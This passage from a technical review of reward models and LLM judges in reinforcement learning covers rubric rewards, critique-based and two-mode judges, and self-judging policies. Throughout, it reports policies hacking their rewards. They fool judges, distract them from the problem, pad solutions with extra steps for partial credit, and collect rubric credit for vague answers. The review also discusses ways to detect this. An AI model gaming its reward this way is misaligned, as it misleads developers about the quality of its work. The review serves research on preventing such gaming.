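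### Better judges or shared weaknesses

These results have two possible explanations. Writing an analysis may make a judge harder to fool, so that the policy has to give better answers to raise its score. Alternatively, a judge trained on gpt-oss-120b's analyses may copy its weaknesses, so that answers that fool the trained judge also fool gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge. A label-only judge has weaknesses that the gold judge does not share, and a policy that exploits them loses gold score.

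For the later part of the Llama runs, the inspected answers clearly support the explanation based on shared weaknesses. It also accounts for the results of the judges trained by reinforcement learning alone, which reasoned before grading but had never seen the gold judge's reasoning. The researchers conclude instead from those judges that supervising a judge's reasoning matters more than supervising its grades. Both explanations could be true. Separating them would require training a reasoning judge on analyses from an unrelated model of similar strength and checking whether the gold scores still rose.

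Human ratings of the policies' answers, which were not collected, would help even more. Without them, the slow rise in gold score before step 700 might reflect real improvement or the start of the deception.

Adding judges may not remove a weakness they share. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes policies that refuse questions they could answer correctly, because the judge used in training treated such answers as doubtful. Training with a jury of judges that shared this tendency had the same effect. The paper also cites evidence that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes, which fits with the finding that a deception a policy learned against a small Qwen judge also worked on GPT-4.1.

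The experiment also included no Bradley–Terry model. It compared judges that reason with judges that don't, so it cannot show whether generative judges resist over-optimisation better than scalar ones. Its label-only judges come closest to a scalar model, since they read one response and return an expected grade computed from a single hidden state. They failed in the way scalar models do, but they were trained on absolute grades instead of preference pairs. A scalar model trained on the same responses might have failed earlier or later.

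### Mathematics with known answers

A program can check the policy's answers to mathematics problems, which removes the risk of a deceived gold judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained policies on grade-school problems against judges that had instructions but no special training. The judges were easy to exploit, and the answers that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions. A policy therefore doesn't need elaborate deception if it can find mistakes that the judge overlooks.

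Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, provide better evidence that written reasoning itself helps. They trained process reward models, which assess each step of a solution as well as the result. Qwen3-32B checked every solution 16 times without an answer key, and the majority vote on each step became its label. They trained three generative judges from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by SFT, then used them to reward 7-billion-parameter policies. The table shows how well two of the judges located errors on ProcessBench, a fixed test, and how accurate the policies became on three mathematics tests.

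| What the judge writes | ProcessBench (F1) | Policy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict only | – | 33.5 |
| A verdict on each step | 67.5 | 34.0 |
| Reasons and a verdict on each step | 65.7 | 41.1 |

The judge that wrote out its reasons was slightly worse at finding errors on the fixed test but trained the best policy. Success was measured against known answers, so imitation of a gold judge cannot explain the result. Rewards based on the known answers gave 38.0%, and random rewards left the policy at 29.7%.

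The size of the benefit is less certain. In the paper's main results table, the averages on the same three tests are 45.1% for the judge with reasons and 42.1% for the judge with step verdicts alone, a gap of 3 points instead of 7. Two of the tests have only 30 problems each, and on each of those the difference is one problem.

The policies also learned to hack the judge that wrote reasons. At first, solutions could take any format, and policies learned to distract the judge from the assigned problem. They earned perfect scores with a test accuracy near zero. Rahman and colleagues then added a format check that gives no reward unless the solution has exactly one final answer and nothing after it. The three policy accuracies in the table come from runs with this check.

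Giving credit for individual steps created new problems. One version of the reward was:

r = 0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

Here k is the number of steps the judge marks correct, n is the total number of steps, and y is 1 if the final verdict is favourable and 0 otherwise. A failed solution with three correct steps out of four earns 0.30. If the policy spreads the same correct work over 27 small steps, it earns 0.39. Policies learned to increase their number of steps, and this reward performed worst of those tested. Another version divided the credit for each step by the number of steps, and policies responded by putting the whole solution into one step.

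The most successful version used the step verdicts only as a filter. Training reinforced a step in a successful solution only if the judge had marked it correct, and discouraged a step in a failed solution only if the judge had marked it wrong. Accuracy rose from 41.1% to 44.0%, but this version also needed a penalty to control the number of steps.

Rahman and colleagues also tried training without a judge, rewarding each solution for matching the most common answer among 16 samples. This worked about as well as using known answers for the first 150 steps, then collapsed when the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

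Reward hacking also happens with rewards that don't come from judges. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching for information. A program could check the reward, but the agent's behaviour took many steps and left room to game it. Much of the work therefore went into designing a reward that the agent could not game.

### Rubric rewards and the errors of the judge

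Medical advice and scientific explanations rarely have one checkable answer, so developers often give the judge a rubric for each prompt. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge, neither specially trained. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel members agreed with human experts about as well as experts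 in similar studies agreed with one another.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
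| New credits that the whole panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |

Optimising a policy against a judge makes the judge's errors more common among the credits the policy gains. On ordinary medical answers, about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions gave credit that the panel would have refused. Late in training, the panel would have refused almost two-thirds of the credits that the policy newly earned. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

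Results on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, confirmed that training against the weaker judge eventually made the policy worse. The policy's score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained against gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end.

The better judge made about one-seventh as many errors as the other, but both made the same kinds of errors. Both judges gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, when it implied something without stating it, or when it merely touched on the right topic. Each kind made up roughly a third of the errors throughout training.

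These figures also give an outside check on gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Even when gpt-oss-120b had explicit criteria, panels unanimously rejected between 15% and 28% of the credits that policies newly earned from it. Grading a response from 0 to 9 without a rubric, as it does in that paper, is a different and probably vaguer task.

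### Gaps in the rubric

A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward worse answers. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. When the same models compared the answers without rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

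Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics left out. About 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. A better judge reduced the damage but did not prevent it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, overall quality, assessed without rubrics, fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it fell by 0.95 and 0.31.

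*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria. Suppose the rubric for the train question has four equally weighted criteria: the answer gives an arrival time, the time is 16:15, the answer shows its working, and it is friendly. Answer A, which is correct but curt, meets two of them and earns 0.5. Answer B, which is wrong, meets three and earns 0.75, because the points for working and friendliness outweigh the point lost for the mistake.

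After training on summed medical rubrics, Qwen3-4B met more of HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, and its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, which concern whether the response makes the right decision for the patient. The researchers call the first measure coverage and the second appropriateness.

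The incentive was visible before any training. Editing the untrained model's answers to mention an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Their method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the train example, one group could contain the two criteria about the arrival time and another the two about presentation. Answer A would get credit for the first group and answer B for the second, so they would tie at 0.5. B loses its lead, but A does not move ahead because the group scores are still added up.

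Grouping also changes how much the policy gains from improving each criterion. Suppose that a group has two easy criteria that the policy meets 90% of the time and a difficult one that it meets 20% of the time. If these are independent, the policy earns the group's reward with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.16. Meeting the difficult criterion one percentage point more often raises this probability by 0.81 points, while the same improvement on an easy criterion raises it by 0.18 points. With a plain sum, both improvements would raise the reward equally.

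ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group, which withholds the credit if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. The table compares ProRubric with other changes to the medical reward, with results averaged over three runs each.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of the criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
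| Sum, with answers limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Regrouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the way they are summed matters. In medicine, a judge that read the whole list and gave one overall score did as well as ProRubric, which makes the elaborate grouping hard to justify there. In science, however, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

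More than 60% of the loss in medicine remained under all of these rewards. The missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues point to could explain part of the remaining loss, but adding such penalties through the failure clauses gained only 2.3 points, less than the spread between runs. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning. SFT on existing good answers to the same kind of prompts reached 66.3, higher than any of the reinforcement learning runs, with coverage about equal to ProRubric's. However, it lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a graduate-level science test by 12 points.

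The effect also varies between subjects. With summed criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers did not establish why it rose. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) found a less favourable result in creative writing with fixed rubrics, where the reward rose steadily while the policy's win rate against its starting version fluctuated without consistently improving.

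Language models supplied all these quality scores, and the choice of model can reverse a result. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two judges compare science answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, in 65.7% and 93.6% of pairs respectively, so the medical result is better supported.

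### Detecting hacking during training

A developer who cannot prevent hacking can try to stop training before it does much harm. The training judge's own score is useless for this, since it usually keeps rising to the end. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes ten responses to each prompt with the rubric in front of it. The researchers then compute the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to these responses, both without the rubric (ℓ_prompt) and with it (ℓ_rubric):

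Δ = average of (ℓ_prompt − ℓ_rubric)

Δ is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy's answers without the rubric become more like its answers with the rubric. In all four main runs, Δ rose and fell with the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak.

But this signal cannot detect a flawed rubric, because it measures only how fully the policy has learned the rubric. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, Δ was still improving at the end of the medical run, even though judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model by then.

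Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to study the detection of reward hacking under controlled conditions. They therefore know which biases the policy may exploit and can observe when the judge's score diverges from real quality. They use this setup to test an agent that looks for the start of hacking in training logs.

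*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks over-optimisation with a second judge, a stronger model from another family. Every 20 training steps, both judges grade the same answers to unseen prompts, and the researchers count the criteria that only the training judge marks as met. To reduce over-optimisation, they leave out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the policy's target keeps changing. The remaining criteria still add up to a single score, so points for easy criteria can compensate for a serious mistake. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before reinforcement learning begins, and developers could combine this with rubric dropout or early stopping.

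## Combined designs and developers' choices

A scalar reward model takes little compute to run and returns finely graded scores, but it cannot write out intermediate steps. A reasoning judge writes out these steps, but its outputs are long, its grades can tie, and its verdicts vary between samples. Several groups have tried to combine the benefits of both, either by building the two into one model or by having a scalar model check a judge's work.

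### A critique followed by a scalar score

Ankner, Paul and colleagues introduced the semi-scalar model CLoud in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (August 2024). They kept Llama 3's original output layer and added a scalar layer beside it. The model reads one response, writes a critique, and then computes a score from the prompt, the response and the critique.

Training starts with SFT on critiques by a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The trained model then writes its own critiques of the same responses, and these replace the larger model's. Finally, the researchers train both layers together on:

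L = −log σ(r(y⁺, c⁺) − r(y⁻, c⁻)) + λ · L_critique

Here c⁺ and c⁻ are the critiques of the preferred and rejected responses, and L_critique is the SFT loss on them, which keeps the model able to write critiques. When the scalar layer was trained on the larger model's critiques instead of their replacements, the win rate of best-of-16 selection on Arena-Hard fell by 3.3 points with the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.6 points with the 70-billion-parameter one. This is probably because the layer came to rely on critiques better than those it would receive in use.

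On RewardBench, CLoud beat ordinary scalar models trained on the same preferences by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 at 70 billion. The gains in best-of-16 selection on Arena-Hard were smaller, at 1.84 and 0.89 points. Llama-3.1-405B labelled the preference pairs, judged the Arena-Hard answers and wrote the critiques used to train CLoud. The scalar models were not trained on those critiques, so some of CLoud's lead may come from the extra training data rather than from writing a critique before each score.

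Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek reproduced CLoud and a Bradley–Terry model with Gemma-2-27B and found almost no benefit from CLoud. It averaged 68.7 on their four test sets, compared with 68.6 for the Bradley–Terry model. On the correctness part of PPE, where a written analysis ought to help most, CLoud scored 62.4 and the Bradley–Terry model 66.7.

*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* describes a later model, Critic-RM, that needs no outside critiques. The model generates its own critiques, a filter keeps the good ones, and the model is then trained on critiques and scores together.

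The scalar layer prevents the ties that whole-number grades produce. It also lets a developer average the scores from several critiques, although for CLoud the largest gain from this was 0.7 points, on reasoning questions. The model must still write text for every response. The level of the scores also remains arbitrary from one prompt to the next, because the loss still depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt.

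### Reasoning only on uncertain cases

In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one pairwise judge to work in two modes. In the fast mode, it outputs A or B as its first token. This makes it a label-only judge with no scalar layer, although the researchers describe the mode as scalar-style. Adding the word "tie" to the prompt switches the judge to the slow mode, in which it writes an analysis before its verdict. They trained the fast mode first and then the slow mode with GRPO, using 20,000 preference pairs and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

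Two measures of confidence decide whether the fast verdict stands:

C_I = |P(A) − P(B)|

C_T = average of −log P(x) over the 20 most likely other tokens

C_I is low when the judge gives the two answers similar probabilities, and C_T is low when some probability goes to tokens that are not verdicts. Each threshold is the average value on training pairs that the fast mode got right. For the larger model, the thresholds are 0.642 for C_I and 15.1 for C_T. Suppose the fast mode gives A a probability of 0.75 and B 0.24 on the train question, and the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over 20 other tokens. C_I is then 0.51 and C_T is 7.6, both below their thresholds, so the judge goes on to write an analysis.

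According to the paper, the slow mode starts only if both measures fall below their thresholds. That rule would accept a 51-to-49 fast verdict as long as other tokens received hardly any probability. It also doesn't fit the results, because a second condition could only reduce the number of cases sent to the slow mode. The combined rule should therefore save more tokens than C_I alone, but it saved fewer on all three test sets with both model sizes. Unless the thresholds differed, the experiments probably used the stricter rule of accepting a fast verdict only when both measures are high.

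The table compares the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter judge with that of a scalar model built from the same base. Token savings are relative to always using the slow mode.

| Scorer | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode only | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 | – |
| Slow mode only | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 | 0% |
| Both modes, two measures | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 | 22.5% |
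| Both modes, C_I only | 91.6 | 87.2 | 73.4 | 84.1 | 41% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 | – |

Combining the modes preserves the slow mode's accuracy with less computation. The researchers prefer to use both measures, but using C_I alone saves nearly twice as many tokens and lowers accuracy by about a quarter of a point. The savings are smaller on hard questions, falling from 39% on RewardBench to 6% on JudgeBench. A comparison takes an average of 19 seconds on one A100 GPU, compared with 26 seconds for the slow mode alone and about 0.12 seconds for the fast mode alone.

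The scalar model comes within 1.1 points without generating any text, and it is ahead on two of the three test sets. It was trained on 26 million pairs, so a developer can apparently get similar accuracy from either much more training data or more computation per verdict.

Wu and colleagues report that the router sent 1,459 of 1,523 correctable fast errors to the slow mode. (Elsewhere, the paper counts 1,803 correctable errors.) That share is high partly because the router sent 61% of all cases there. They also calculate that always trusting whichever mode was right would give 90.3% on JudgeBench, and conclude that better routing is the main opportunity. But much of that apparent room for improvement could be luck, because two judges with accuracies of 65% and 72% and unrelated errors would reach 90% by the same calculation, and two coin flips would reach 75%.

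The main remaining weakness is confident mistakes, which the training loss does little to correct. The fast mode's loss is −log σ(P(correct) − P(wrong)), plus a penalty on other tokens. The Bradley–Terry form would subtract logits instead. If the judge gives the correct letter a probability of only 5%, the gradient raising that letter's log-odds is about 0.07 under this loss, compared with 0.95 under ordinary cross-entropy.

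This could matter a great deal in reinforcement learning. If a policy found answers on which the fast mode was confidently wrong, the judge would never write an analysis of them, and policies have readily learned to exploit judges that output only a label. Wu and colleagues tested the judge only on fixed test sets. The judge also works only on pairs of answers, so a developer would still have to convert its verdicts into rewards.

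### A scalar model that filters judgments

DeepSeek-GRM samples multiple judgments, putting the responses in a new random order each time, and adds up the scores. With 32 judgments on a scale from 1 to 10, the sum ranges from 32 to 320, so ties are rare. Because a plain sum would count poor judgments as much as good ones, a scalar model filters the judgments first.

Liu and colleagues trained the filter, which they call the meta RM, with binary cross-entropy to predict whether a single judgment is correct, so its score has an absolute meaning that a Bradley–Terry score lacks. They count only the half of the judgments that the meta RM scores highest.

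Suppose four judgments of the train question give answer A scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, and answer B scores of 3, 4, 9 and 8. The totals are 22 for A and 24 for B, so B, the wrong answer, wins. If the meta RM rates the first two judgments highest and only those are counted, the totals become 15 for A and 7 for B, and A wins.

Filtering judgments with the meta RM can produce the right verdict even when most of the judgments are wrong, which a vote alone cannot do. This requires the judge to have written at least one sound analysis and the meta RM to recognise it. A judgment counts as correct if its scores agree with the label, so the meta RM may also learn to give high scores to judgments that reach the right verdict by luck, with bad reasoning. The filter adds a forward pass for each judgment and doesn't reduce the amount of text generated, since the judge has to write all the analyses before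 the meta RM can discard any.

### What developers use

DeepSeek has since dropped scalar reward models for training its main language models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check, and a generative judge guided by rubrics for other tasks. The policy itself serves as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains the same network to produce responses and to assess them.

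They give two reasons. The first is that the scoring is highly robust because the model's reasoning ability carries over into its assessments. The second is that the model needs few human annotations because it "leverages its own logic to generalize across complex tasks". They give no figures for either claim and no comparison with a scalar model.

The Kimi models of Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, follow a similar approach. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes combining rewards for checkable tasks with a "self-critique rubric reward", in which the model evaluates its own outputs. The self-critique reward is meant to extend alignment "from static into open-ended domains", meaning tasks without a checkable answer. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, it uses pairwise comparisons. They say the 2026 successor, Kimi K3, uses an agentic judge that writes a rubric and ranks the candidates in a tournament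 of pairwise comparisons.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines an agentic judge as one that carries out explicit checks and uses the results in its verdict. At least one step must obtain evidence, verify something specific or reconsider a judgment in light of another check. Repeatedly asking for the same overall score does not qualify. TIR-Judge would meet this definition when it runs code to check an answer.

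Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated. Their company built a calibrated alternative, so they have an interest in raising this, but the omission is real. Calibration probably matters less for a tournament, which needs only correct comparisons, than for a judge whose probabilities are used directly as rewards.

NVIDIA has published both scalar reward models and generative judges. Wu and colleagues list Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B among the scalar models. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA's researchers trained policies against scalar models even though the paper's generative judges were more accurate. These research releases from 2024 and 2025 do not show which scorer NVIDIA uses to train its current Nemotron models.

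Scalar models are still common in research. Agnihotri and Kapoor call Bradley–Terry models the default, as Lambert does in his textbook, and Huang and colleagues built their 2026 method, R2M, on Skywork's scalar model. But published experiments often use small policies and freely available scorers, so these examples don't show that any leading developer kept a scalar model in 2026.

A developer's choice is also not a controlled comparison. DeepSeek-V4 has a new architecture, and its developers replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation from more than ten specialist models, so its performance cannot be credited to the judge. The choice may depend on circumstances that few other developers share. A company that is already training a very capable model can use that model as its judge, whereas a small developer may get more accurate scores from an 8-billion-parameter scalar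 model than from the model it is training.

### Letting the policy judge itself

The main argument for a self-judging policy is that the judge improves along with the policy, whereas a policy may eventually solve problems whose solutions a fixed scorer cannot assess. *Generative Verifiers* supports training both skills in one model, since it found that learning to solve problems also improved verification. But *S2J* found that models often misjudge answers to problems they can solve, so a self-judging policy also needs training on judgments, which DeepSeek's developers provide.

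The main argument against having a policy judge its own outputs is that the judge would share the policy's errors. Suppose a policy answers 20% of questions wrongly. A separate judge that misses one in five wrong answers would reward mistakes on 4% of questions. A judge that has the same misconceptions as the policy and misses four in five would reward mistakes on 16%. Reinforcement learning would then make the missed mistakes more common, and the score would not reveal them.

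Joint training adds a further difficulty because the judge's standard changes while the policy is learning to meet it. If the average reward rises, the answers may have improved, or the judge may have started giving higher scores to answers of the same quality. GRPO cancels out a score increase that applies equally to every response in a group, but not a growing bias toward a particular style. Labels from outside the model keep the standard stable. Without them, training can collapse, as it did when Rahman and colleagues rewarded a policy for matching its own most common answer. Needing few human annotations saves money, but it also leaves fewer opportunities to catch an error that the policy and the judge share.

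An experiment could separate these effects by training copies of the same policy with different judges: the policy itself, a frozen copy of it, and an unrelated model of similar ability. The results could then be checked against known answers or human ratings. The frozen copy would share the policy's initial errors but would not change during training, so comparing its run with the self-judged run would isolate the effect of training the policy and judge together.
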